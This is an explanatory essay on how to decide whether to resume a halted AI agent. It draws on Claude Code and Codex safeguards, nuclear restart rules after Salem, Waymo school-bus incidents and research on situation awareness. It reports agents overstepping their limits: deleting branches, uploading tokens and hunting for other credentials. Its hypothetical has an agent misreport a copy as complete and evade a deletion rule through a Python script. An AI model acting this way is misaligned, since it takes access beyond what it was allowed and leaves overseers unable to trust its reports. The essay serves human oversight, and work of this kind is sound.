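# What a human must understand before resuming a halted AI agent

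## How AI agents are halted and restarted

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. The model itself only produces text. When it writes a request to open a file or run a command, known as a tool call, a surrounding program called the harness carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next request. Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, describes the work as a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts, checks the result and repeats until the task is finished. A single message from the user can lead to any number of tool calls.

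Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair the login page of a web service. The agent reads the code, edits four files, installs a library, starts a test server, runs the tests and pushes the new version to a repository that the whole team uses. Reading the code changes nothing, but the edited files stay on the disk, the server keeps running, and a colleague may build on the pushed code within minutes. Each step also depends on the ones before it, so if the agent mistook the live database for the test database early on, the mistake affects everything it does afterward. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists several similar cases from the company's internal incident log: an agent deleted remote branches of a repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to run migrations, which alter a database's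 structure, on a production database.

An agent is halted when it stops and cannot continue until a person or a rule allows it to. Resuming the agent means letting it continue the same task from where it stopped, and the reviewer is the person who decides whether it may. The reviewer may have been using another window, or asleep, during most of the steps before the halt. Some reviewers oversee many agents. Claude Code, for example, lists background sessions and, according to Anthropic, shows whether each one is working, waiting for the user or done.

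### Five kinds of halt

The most familiar halt is the permission prompt, in which the agent asks for approval of one pending action. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic, Claude Code shows a prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. A prompt to delete a folder called "build" shows which folder will be deleted, but not whether it holds the only copy of something or what the agent plans to do next. Some prompts also expire. If an agent in auto mode, where software does most of the approving, tries to delete a critical directory such as the user's home directory, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code denies the command and the session continues, so a reviewer who was away may return to find that the agent is no longer halted and has taken a different approach.

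In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, checks actions before they run and can block them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) attributes the change partly to users' habit of approving almost every prompt. Most blocks don't halt the agent, because the harness sends the denial back to it and it looks for a safer way. OpenAI reports that in internal use its programming agent, Codex, finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. At Cursor, which makes another such agent, the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in only about 7% of chats.

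When blocks accumulate and a person has to step in, that person gets little explanation. In most Claude Code sessions, the only reason given for a block is the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". The classifier that issues the blocks also works from partial evidence. It usually reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so that hostile text on a web page cannot influence it. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, when an agent acts on "job abc123" the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job ID or made it up. The reviewer sees the same halt whether the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure, which is the usual cause of repeated blocks, or the agent keeps pushing towards something the user would not want.

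An agent's question shows where it noticed a doubt. Anthropic trains its models on ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing over assuming. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an analysis of millions of interactions, which found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. The question doesn't show the doubts that the agent settled without asking. When one user wrote "cancel my job", the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without clarifying questions, so a run without questions is weak evidence that the task was clear.

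After a technical fault, such as a crash or a lost connection, the reviewer knows that something failed but little about how far the last action got. A command that was copying records when the program crashed may have copied all of them, some or none. A reviewer can also mistake a fault for a safety judgement. If Anthropic's server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action, and it can stop the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

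Finally, a person can order a stop. A reviewer who ordered it knows the reason, but a colleague reviewing it on the next shift may not find it in the record. The agent may have been about to do damage, or someone may just have wanted to add a detail. If the stop interrupted a command, the reviewer also can't be sure what the command completed, as after a crash.

### What survives a halt and what gets lost

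How much survives a halt depends first on whether the agent's program is still running. While the agent waits at a prompt, the harness holds back the pending action, but any server or long calculation the agent started earlier keeps running. After a crash or a closed terminal, someone has to reload the session from its saved transcript. According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, reloading a Claude Code session restores the agent's active goal, any scheduled tasks that have not expired, and the conversation with its tool calls and their results. It does not rerun a tool call that the crash interrupted or restart commands that were running in the background. A note added to the transcript records that those background commands never finished, but the agent reads it only with the user's next message.

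Reloading can also change the limits on the agent without the user noticing. Claude Code usually restores the permission mode when the user resumes from a terminal, but it drops some launch options, including a settings file named on the command line. If that file contained rules forbidding certain actions, the resumed agent works without them until someone names the file again. The active goal's turn count and timer restart from zero, so they no longer show how long the agent has worked on the task.

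An agent's credentials, including any keys it found for itself, still work after almost any halt unless they expire or someone revokes them. In one of Anthropic's cases, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A reviewer who saw only the error would not know which credentials the agent now had.

Half-finished changes persist too, and waiting can do harm. If an agent has renamed a database column and halts before it updates the code that reads the column, the service stays broken until someone finishes or reverses the change. The agent may also have queued other actions behind the one that caused the halt. Anthropic describes a long session at the company in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on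 hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anyone restarting such a session would need to know about the queued commands as well as the one on the screen.

An agent's memory of its instructions is less durable than its files. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the user's instructions share that space with file contents and command output. As the window fills, Claude Code compacts the session, replacing the conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic, it then immediately re-reads up to five of the files the agent has used, choosing those modified most recently, but restores only the location of any file over 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The project's main instruction file survives compaction, but instructions that the user gave only in conversation may be lost.

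This affects prohibitions most. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a boundary and blocks pushes to the shared repository. But it finds the boundary by re-reading the transcript at every check, so the boundary can be lost if compaction removes the message. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anything that must hold. Claude Code can also compact a conversation that its user leaves idle, so a prohibition may disappear during the halt while the reviewer assumes nothing is changing.

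### The reviewer's options

The narrowest response to a halt is to allow one action. In auto mode the user can do this by message, but the message has to name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because a force-push overwrites a branch's history and the user has not said which branch. Some blocks cannot be lifted by message. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

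A reviewer can instead allow a whole class of actions, by a lasting rule or a change of mode. A rule may permit only one test command, or it may permit any Python command, which allows nearly anything because a script can delete files or send data as easily as it can run a test. Claude Code suspends such broad rules while auto mode is on. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, some prompts offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the displayed command and removes most later prompts.

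Resuming with new instructions suits a run that went wrong through a misunderstanding. It corrects what the agent will do next but leaves its earlier changes in place, so the reviewer may want to roll those back. Claude Code saves a checkpoint at each user message and can restore the files, the conversation or both. However, Anthropic says checkpoints do not track changes that shell commands made to files, and they miss most edits by subagents, the helper agents to which the main agent delegates work. Restoring a checkpoint also cannot recall an email. Restoring only the conversation is risky because the agent no longer has a record of edits that are still on the disk.

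The reviewer can also hand the decision to someone who knows the system better. The transcript gives that colleague a record of the conversation, but not access to the processes and logins on the reviewer's machine. As a last resort, the reviewer can end the run, which prevents further tool calls but does not repair any damage already done.

### Approving an action and resuming a run

Allowing one action and resuming a run are different decisions, though they may take the same keystroke. A reviewer can read a command before approving it, but resuming the run allows commands that the agent has not written yet, and the decision to resume depends on everything the agent has done and assumed so far. The reviewer can be right to approve a harmless file listing and still have no grounds for letting the agent continue.

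According to Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026, Claude Code's auto mode pauses if the classifier blocks an action three times in a row or twenty times in total. Claude Code then goes back to prompting the user. Approving the prompted action runs it and also resumes auto mode, so the agent returns to working without routine prompts. A reviewer who wants to allow the action without resuming auto mode can switch the session to Manual mode. Users cannot change the thresholds, and the total count persists through the session until it reaches twenty and triggers a fallback.

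In an early test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If such errors were random, an agent that did nothing wrong would collect twenty blocks in about 5,000 actions. The errors can cluster, because an unfamiliar server or storage bucket can set off the same false alarm repeatedly, but twenty blocks in a few hundred actions still need an explanation before anyone resumes the agent.

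The rule halts a session only if there is someone to ask. In Anthropic's earlier engineering account, the harness terminated an unattended run at the limit. Under the present rule, if an unattended run has no tool set up to answer prompts, the blocked action does not run but Claude keeps working, so no reviewer is asked to make a decision.

Codex has different thresholds for halting an agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, as it stood in May 2026, describes a second agent that reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex works. Codex aborts the turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews in the same turn. The ten-in-fifty test catches a recent cluster of denials, while Claude Code's total also includes denials scattered across a long session. Codex distinguishes faults from refusals by instructing its agent that a timeout alone does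 not prove an action is dangerous. A user can approve a denied action, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewing agent may still deny it. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review in the summer of 2026, so details may have changed. Aborting the turn does not clear the agent's context. OpenAI explains that when the user sends a new message in the same conversation, the prompt for the new turn includes the messages and tool calls from previous turns.

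## What must be known before a restart

Since the 1980s, the nuclear industry has had written rules on what staff must find out before restarting a reactor that has shut down unexpectedly. The rules followed two failures, three days apart, at the Salem power plant in New Jersey. Staff at Salem saw that the reactor had stopped safely but did not check what had stopped it, a mistake that the reviewer of an AI agent can easily repeat.

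### Two failures at Salem

On February 22, 1983, while Unit 1 of the Salem plant was starting up, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the reactor protection system sent an automatic shutdown signal. Two circuit breakers should have opened and cut the power that holds the control rods out of the core. Neither opened, and a reactor that does not shut down when it should can melt its core. An operator shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment, so nobody noticed that the automatic shutdown had failed. On February 25, the plant was starting up again when another automatic signal came, and both breakers again stayed closed. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1*, a review of Salem's procedures, an operator shut the reactor down manually about 30 seconds later.

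A computer printed out the sequence of events on February 22, giving the plant's owner evidence of the first failure. But Dircks (1983) told the NRC's commissioners in *Salem Restart Evaluation* that the owner did not examine the printout closely until February 26, after NRC inspectors had begun asking questions.

Workers had also repaired the breakers once already. After a breaker failed at the neighboring Unit 2 in January, they cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the undervoltage trip attachments on Unit 1's breakers as well. These attachments turn the electrical signal into a mechanical pull. Both breakers operated correctly on February 20 but failed two days later.

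### The restart criteria

NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (July 1983), better known as Generic Letter 83-28, went to every company that ran or was building a reactor. It called for programs to ensure that the causes of unscheduled shutdowns, and the response of the safety equipment, were "fully understood prior to plant restart". According to NRC's *Issue 75*, the companies also needed equipment that could record and display the data for such a diagnosis.

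NRC staff collected the best features of the companies' replies into guidelines with four restart criteria. To meet them, the review team must have determined the root cause of the shutdown and the sequence of events, and someone must have taken near-term action to remedy the cause. An analysis must also show that the major safety systems responded within their specified limits, and the review must not have uncovered a new safety concern, such as a fault that recurs much more often than expected. If any criterion is not met, a separate committee has to assess the event independently.

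Two people must agree to the restart. One leads the review team, is at least a shift supervisor, and holds or has held a senior operator's license. The other is an engineer trained in how a plant behaves during such events. If either disagrees, the plant stays down until the committee has reviewed the shutdown.

The guidelines also call for procedures to preserve physical evidence. At Salem, someone lubricated one of the failed trip attachments and worked it by hand before the manufacturer, Westinghouse, received it. Westinghouse could then neither confirm nor rule out friction as the cause, because the handling would have hidden it. A reviewer who restores an agent's files before saving the trace can destroy evidence in the same way.

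### Seven restart conditions for an AI agent

The restart conditions for an agent adopt the NRC's criteria for reactors where they apply, and add several facts that a reactor's operators can take for granted. A reactor does the same job after a restart as before, takes no new instructions in conversation, and is left by a successful shutdown in a state its designers planned for. An agent decides its own next step, may have lost some of its instructions, and can stop halfway through a change.

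1. Why the agent halted. This corresponds to the NRC's root cause. The reviewer needs to know what triggered the halt, such as a rule against deletions, and also what led the agent to that point.
2. What the agent has done and which effects persist. The sequence of events comes from the reactor rules. The persisting effects are an addition, since an agent leaves behind edited files, running programs and sent messages.
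3. Whether the safeguards worked. This comes straight from the reactor rules, and it includes safeguards that should have acted earlier and did not.
4. What has changed since the halt. The reactor rules require that someone has remedied the cause. With an agent, the reviewer also has to find out what other people and programs have changed in the meantime, because the agent's context still describes the situation before the halt.
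5. What the agent will do next, and with what permissions. This is an addition for agents.
6. What the user asked for and forbade. This is also an addition.
7. What can be undone. This last addition determines how sure the reviewer has to be of everything else.

The NRC's concern about recurring faults applies to the reason for the halt. If an agent is blocked five times in a day for the same reason, the fifth block needs more explanation than the first. A reviewer who has established all seven facts has what human-factors researchers call situation awareness for this decision.

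### A halted database migration

Suppose an employee at a retailer asks an agent on a Friday afternoon to move 480,000 customer records from an old database table to a new one. At 11 p.m. the agent writes a command to delete the old table, but a rule that requires permission for all table deletions halts it with a prompt. On Monday morning the employee's colleague opens the session and finds the command, the table's name and the agent's statement that the copy is complete.

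The agent halted because the rule holds every table deletion, so the halt alone is no sign that this deletion is wrong. The agent tried to delete the old table because it took that to be the last step of the migration.

Next the reviewer looks at what the agent has done and finds that only 478,800 of the 480,000 old records reached the new table. The table rejected the other 1,200 because their phone numbers were too long for one of its columns, and the agent called the copy complete because the copy command had ended without an error. Deleting the old table would destroy the only full copy of those records, so the reviewer cannot approve the command. The agent also switched the web shop to the new table at 10 p.m. on Friday, and the shop has been saving new customers there all weekend.

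The trace shows that at 10:49 p.m. the agent ran the same deletion from inside a Python script. The rule checks only commands that the agent sends to the database directly, so it missed this one. The deletion failed, and the old table still exists, because a reporting program happened to have the table locked. As at Salem on February 22, a safeguard failed and the outcome hid the failure. Even if the reviewer wanted the table gone, the agent should not resume until someone has removed its database account's right to delete.

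The reviewer then asks colleagues what has changed since Friday and learns that one of them corrected 60 addresses in the old table on Sunday. The agent's context contains neither those corrections nor the weekend's new customers. If it resumed and tried to repair the copy by overwriting the new table with the old one, it would erase every customer who signed up over the weekend. The reviewer can still let the agent continue, but only with instructions to merge the two tables.

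The next item on the agent's task list is to delete old backups to free up disk space. Approving the prompt would let the agent run the displayed command and then move on to the backups, which its account is allowed to delete.

The user's first message on Friday included the sentence "Keep the old table until accounts has closed the month." The harness compacted the conversation at 9 p.m., and the summary left that sentence out. The instruction alone settles the question of the deletion, whatever the row counts show. A reviewer can find it in about a minute, so it makes sense to read the user's messages before counting rows.

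Finally, the reviewer checks what can be undone. The latest backup of the old table dates from Thursday night, so deleting the table would permanently erase Friday's changes. Renaming it would also take it out of use, and anyone could reverse that in seconds.

The reviewer refuses the deletion, removes the agent's permission to delete and writes the user's prohibition down as a rule. The agent can then resume, with instructions to copy the 1,200 missing records, carry over the corrected addresses and leave the old table alone. The permission prompt would be identical if all 480,000 records had reached the new table, a tested backup were an hour old, the script had never run, no further deletions were planned and the user had asked for the old table to be deleted. In that case, the reviewer should approve the deletion.

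### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped for those signals. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop, and there was no crash.

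Waymo's remote workers advise its cars but do not drive them. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says that the workers do not monitor any car continuously. They answer a request within seconds, on average, and then return to a pool to wait for the next one. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of them are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. A car may reject their advice. In Austin the car followed it, so a one-word answer was in effect a decision to resume.

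The question covered only the first restart condition, the reason for the halt. It was a good question because a correct answer should have kept the car stopped. But the wording quoted by the NTSB did not include what the car would do after a "No". If the worker had been asked whether the car should drive past the bus, the decision would have included the car's next action and the risk of hitting a child who might be crossing, which cannot be undone. It is uncertain whether that wording would have prevented the mistake, because the NTSB has not published what the worker's screen displayed or why the worker answered "No".

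All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned assured it that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites the Austin case as grounds for doubt. The report raises the possibility that a slow connection gave the worker outdated information. That seems unlikely given Waymo's figures, which put the median one-way delay to its American centers at about 150 milliseconds, though a single connection can be much slower.

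The NRC's requirement that two people agree suggests a better safeguard. If the two responsible people at a nuclear plant disagree, the reactor stays down until someone else has reviewed the situation. The car had stopped on its own, and the worker's answer contradicted its reason for stopping. A similar rule would have kept the car waiting until a second worker had checked or the bus had folded in its arms, a delay the law requires anyway.

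No one can establish seven facts in a few seconds, so for exchanges this short, designers have to settle most of the restart conditions in advance. For example, they can decide what the car does after each possible answer and require proof for every answer except the cautious one.

The NTSB was still investigating in November 2026 and had not announced a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began.

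Waymo had already found a fault in its fleet that could make a car stop for a school bus and then set off too early. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that it had corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025. The car in Austin passed the bus eight weeks later. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction had been adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction. The blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

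NHTSA has not concluded that the correction failed. Waymo described a fault in the car's own reasoning, but in Austin the car moved off after a person gave a wrong answer. The same violation may therefore have at least two causes, and fixing one would not fix the other. The owner of the Salem plant was in a similar position after the January repairs, when the breakers worked once and then failed.

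Another Waymo recall shows how quickly permission to move can become outdated. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car followed a police officer's hand signals at an intersection, then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision occurred. The article gives no further detail. A reviewer's approval likewise rests on how things stood when the reviewer looked.

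### The collision in Santa Monica

Eleven days after the Austin incident, on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), also a preliminary report, the girl came out quickly from between two vehicles in a queue. The car was traveling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its right headlight and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

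A remote worker, also in Novi, called 911 and only later directed the car out of the traffic lane to the curb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The worker allowed only this short movement and did not send the car on to its next passenger.

The decision after the car hit a child was easier than the one in Austin, because nobody could mistake the collision for a routine stop. Waymo assigns collisions to a specialist team in the United States with extra training, while a question about a bus goes to any available worker certified for that type of request. Moving the car before the police came changed the scene, although the car's cameras and a school camera had recorded the collision. NHTSA's investigation also covers Waymo's response after the impact, according to Education Week (2026), so regulators may still find fault with that response.

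### Waiting until the cause is understood

The NRC's rule amounts to "do not resume until the cause is understood". As an argument about AI agents, it has five premises.

1. An unexpected halt is evidence that something has gone wrong with the agent, its instructions, its surroundings or a safeguard.
2. Halting the agent does not remove the cause.
3. While the cause remains, resuming can lead to the same failure again, possibly at a point where nothing catches it.
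4. A reviewer who does not understand the cause cannot tell whether it is gone.
5. A repeated failure would cost more than the wait.

If all five premises hold, the reviewer should wait. Salem supports the premises that a cause outlasts a halt and can produce another failure. Shutting down the reactor on February 22 did not free the breakers, and they failed again at the next automatic signal. The other premises are open to objections.

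### Most halts are false alarms

If nearly every halt is harmless, a halt is weak evidence of a problem, and investigating each one wastes time. Waymo's letter partly supports this objection. Its cars request help even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before a worker answers. People outside the industry don't know how many of the remaining requests are false alarms, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their workers intervene. These requests are probably harder than average, since the cars have not resolved them by the time a person replies.

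Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed problem would do. Suppose one halt in a hundred is a real problem and each check takes three minutes. Reviewers then spend five hours for every problem they find. Five hours is too much if the typical problem is a badly named file in a private folder, but very little if it is the loss of a customer table. A reviewer can therefore first ask whether the agent's next steps can be undone, and approve the restart without further checks if those steps are confined to a copy of the data that anyone can restore.

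Reviewers must know what caused a halt before they can call it a false alarm. They might find, for example, that an unfamiliar server name triggered the rule. A harmless cause doesn't show that the safeguards worked, either. Low water in a steam generator is a good reason for a reactor to shut down, but an engineer at Salem who asked only why the signal came would have missed the broken breakers. People who see frequent false alarms also learn to restart without looking, as happened with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s.

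### The cause may be unknowable

A language model performs billions of numerical operations to produce a command, and no reviewer can trace through them to find the reason for a bad one. If reviewers had to do this to understand the cause, the agent could never resume.

Engineers never found a single cause at Salem either. Westinghouse was left with several possible causes, including friction, dirt, bent parts and misadjustment, and classed them all as maintenance problems. The NRC's consultant, the Franklin Research Center, identified two ways the attachment could have failed and a list of contributing factors that added up, "with no one main cause". Once the failed devices had been lubricated, nobody could make them fail again. NRC staff decided that the predominant cause was wear, made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance, and concluded that the cause had been "sufficiently identified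 for restart".

It was sufficient because of measures that did not depend on knowing exactly which contributor was to blame, according to the evaluation that Dircks sent to the commissioners. The owner installed new trip attachments with the latest design changes. The manufacturer tested them 25 times before installation and the plant tested them ten more times afterward, without a failure. The owner also wrote the breakers' first maintenance procedure and committed to measuring every six months how much force they needed to open. Some work could wait until after the restart, such as finding out how many times a breaker can operate before it needs replacing.

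The tests alone would not have been enough, because a device that fails 8% of the time still has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing 35 independent tests in a row. The new parts, the maintenance and the repeated measurements made up for that.

A reviewer can hold an agent to the same standard. In the database example, the trace shows that the prohibition had dropped out of the agent's context and that the agent treated the copy as complete because the copy command had finished. The reviewer can act on these explanations by restoring the prohibition and checking the row count, and does not need to know how the model's internal workings produced the delete command. Removing the account's permission to delete works even if both explanations are wrong.

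The comparison is limited because a breaker performs the same movement each time it opens, so 35 successes are evidence about the next attempt, whereas an agent's next step may be unlike anything in its tests. Successful test runs are therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a breaker, and it matters more to limit what the agent can do. Koopman asks how anyone can be confident that a self-driving company's next "it's fixed" is true, given that Waymo seems to have had two failed fixes for the school-bus problem. Even a diagnosis that sounds complete, like the one in Waymo's recall report, needs checking against what happens after the restart.

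When the cause stays unclear even at this practical level, the decision should pass to someone less eager to get the machine running again. Salem's revised procedures require the staff to investigate if they cannot positively determine why a reactor shut down, and a review committee examines the results.

### Staying halted can do harm

The NRC's rule is based on the assumption that a stopped reactor is safer than a running one. An agent halted halfway through a change can leave a service broken, and a car stopped in a traffic lane is an obstacle. In such cases, waiting can do more harm than a repeat of the failure would.

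Waymo's recall report shows that moving a stopped vehicle to avoid blocking others can itself be risky, although no collisions resulted. Waymo designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements. With this software, a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive past the stop arm. The correction stopped the cars from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped when required.

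Often the reviewer can reduce the harm of a halt without resuming the task. The worker in Santa Monica did this by sending the car to the curb. Waymo has also built a tool that lets a specially trained worker prompt a car stopped in the outer lane of a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Similarly, a reviewer can let an agent finish or reverse the one change that is keeping the service down, and then halt it again. The reviewer needs to understand only that change, which is much less work than understanding the whole run.

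The objection is stronger against halting an entire fleet. Over its first 127 million driverless miles, Waymo counted 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. If people drove themselves instead of taking those rides, a complete halt would probably lead to more injuries than the school-bus fault. But a company can also halt only the part of its service where the unexplained failure occurs, which is the idea behind staged restarts.

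In November 2026, after California had barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, the company took them off freeways nationwide while it worked on a remedy (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The cars had been involved in eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. A year earlier, the Austin school district had asked Waymo for a narrower halt, during the hours when school buses were running. Waymo declined in early December because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The car that received the wrong answer passed the bus about five weeks later, at 7:55 on a Monday morning.

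## How people lose track of a system that runs itself

Someone can sit in front of an agent for its whole run and still not be able to state the seven facts that justify restarting it. Pilots, plant operators and drivers have the same difficulty with the automated systems they supervise. In many experiments, people who supervised automation knew less about the state of the work than people who did more of it themselves, and took longer to recover when the automation failed. Researchers disagree about how general this effect is and which kinds of automation cause it.

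### Perceiving, understanding and foreseeing

Most of this research uses a definition of situation awareness that the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1988. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report largely about military systems, uses it too. The definition has three levels, which the halted database migration can illustrate.

1. Perception. The reviewer sees that the old table has 480,000 records and the new one has 478,800 of them.
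2. Comprehension. The reviewer understands that 1,200 customers are missing from the new table, so the old table is the only complete copy.
3. Projection. The reviewer foresees that approving the prompt will destroy those records, and that the agent will then start deleting backups.

A person can reach one level without reaching the next. A reviewer who reads both row counts but doesn't compare them has reached only the first. The agent's false statement that the copy is complete makes the reviewer more likely to skip the comparison, because they can accept the statement instead of working out what the numbers mean.

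People can also be well aware of one part of a situation and almost unaware of another. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a presentation to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley analyzes the crash of a Boeing 757 flying from Miami to Cali, Colombia. The crew meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo and entered "R", its label on their map. In the flight computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and then several minutes to work out what had happened. They turned back toward Cali but kept descending. Their display showed the route clearly but no terrain, and although they knew their altitude, Endsley finds no sign that they knew how close the ground was.

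The crew focused on the wrong turn and corrected it, but the more dangerous problem remained. Similarly, a reviewer may deal with a blocked command and overlook what the agent is about to do next.

### Freezing a simulation to test awareness

Asking people how aware they are doesn't work well, because they can't report what they failed to notice. Endsley's alternative is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter runs a task in a simulator, freezes it at a random moment and hides the displays. The operator then answers questions about the situation, and the experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's data. The questions cover all three levels, so a pilot might have to give the aircraft's altitude, say whether it matches the assigned one, and predict where the aircraft will be in two minutes.

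A halt is a natural time to run such a test. An experimenter could hide the session and ask the reviewer which files the agent has changed, whether any of the user's prohibitions apply to the pending command, and what the agent will do after it. But SAGAT measures what people know from memory, and the reviewer of a halted agent can usually look things up. A reviewer who remembers nothing about the run but knows where to find the row counts may decide better than one who watched it all and remembers it slightly wrong. In a fairer test, the experimenter would leave the trace open and record which facts the reviewer finds and how quickly.

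### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who supervise an automated system can become less able to notice its failures and take over. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The "loop" is the cycle of observing a process, deciding what to do, acting and observing the result. Endsley divides the problem into a loss of skill and a loss of situation awareness, and attributes the loss of awareness to lapses of vigilance, complacency, changed feedback and passive processing.

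People lose vigilance when they spend a long time watching for something that rarely happens. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes monitoring as scanning displays and acting only when necessary. People in experiments rate this work as demanding, even though it involves little action.

Complacency is excessive trust in a system that has nearly always worked. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-80 took off from Detroit with the wrong setting for its flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. The crew had not checked the setting themselves, and the automatic system they relied on to warn them failed. The plane crashed, killing all but one of the people on board. A warning system that has broken down is as silent as one that has found nothing wrong. The same is true of the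 filters that check an agent's commands, such as the rule in the database example that missed a deletion inside a Python script.

Automation changes the feedback operators get because it stands between them and the process. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that gradually lost power in one engine. The pilot did not notice because the autopilot compensated. When it could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. An AI agent can hide a fault in the same way if it gets past a rejected login by finding other credentials.

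Passive processing means judging decisions that someone or something else has made. For example, a driver who approves a suggested route only has to find nothing wrong with it, and may never learn about the alternatives they would have had to compare to choose a route themselves. Reviewing an agent's pending command is also passive processing.

People lose skill more slowly than awareness, over months or years without practice. This loss matters even for an agent's reviewer, who seldom has to take over the controls as a pilot does. A developer who has not written a database migration for two years is also worse at spotting a bad one.

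These causes call for different remedies. Slides published by the National Academies relate complacency to the first of Endsley's levels. With more automation, people look less at the process and miss the failure. At the second level, people notice that something is wrong but do not understand what the automation is doing, so they intervene incorrectly, too late or not at all. A halt acts as an alarm, which helps someone who was not looking but does little for someone who is looking and cannot make sense of what they see.

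Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about its state and the less likely they are to be able to take over. A user has reason to read every trace if an agent fails in one run out of five, but almost nobody will if it fails in one out of five hundred, even though each failure may be just as serious.

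### Experiments in which the automation fails

In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and a colleague gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make or recommend decisions. Some people kept more control than others. Then the expert system failed, and they had to decide for themselves. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide, and medium levels of automation preserved awareness and recovery better than full automation did. The researchers concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause of the lost awareness.

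*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports a later, larger comparison of ten levels of automation, with 30 subjects. A 1997 paper by Kaber and Endsley appears to describe the same experiment in more detail, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Students watched colored boxes move toward the center of a screen at different speeds. They earned points for eliminating a box and lost points if it reached the center. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students had to plan.

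The levels differed in how the student and the computer divided four jobs: monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random intervals, and the student had to work by hand for one minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the task three times and asked SAGAT questions.

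Automating the last job, carrying out the chosen option, improved performance the most while everything worked, but it also impaired recovery the most after a failure. Recovery was slowest at two levels of automation where boxes were queued in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley suggest that queuing led the students to think more about future boxes and less about what was happening on the screen.

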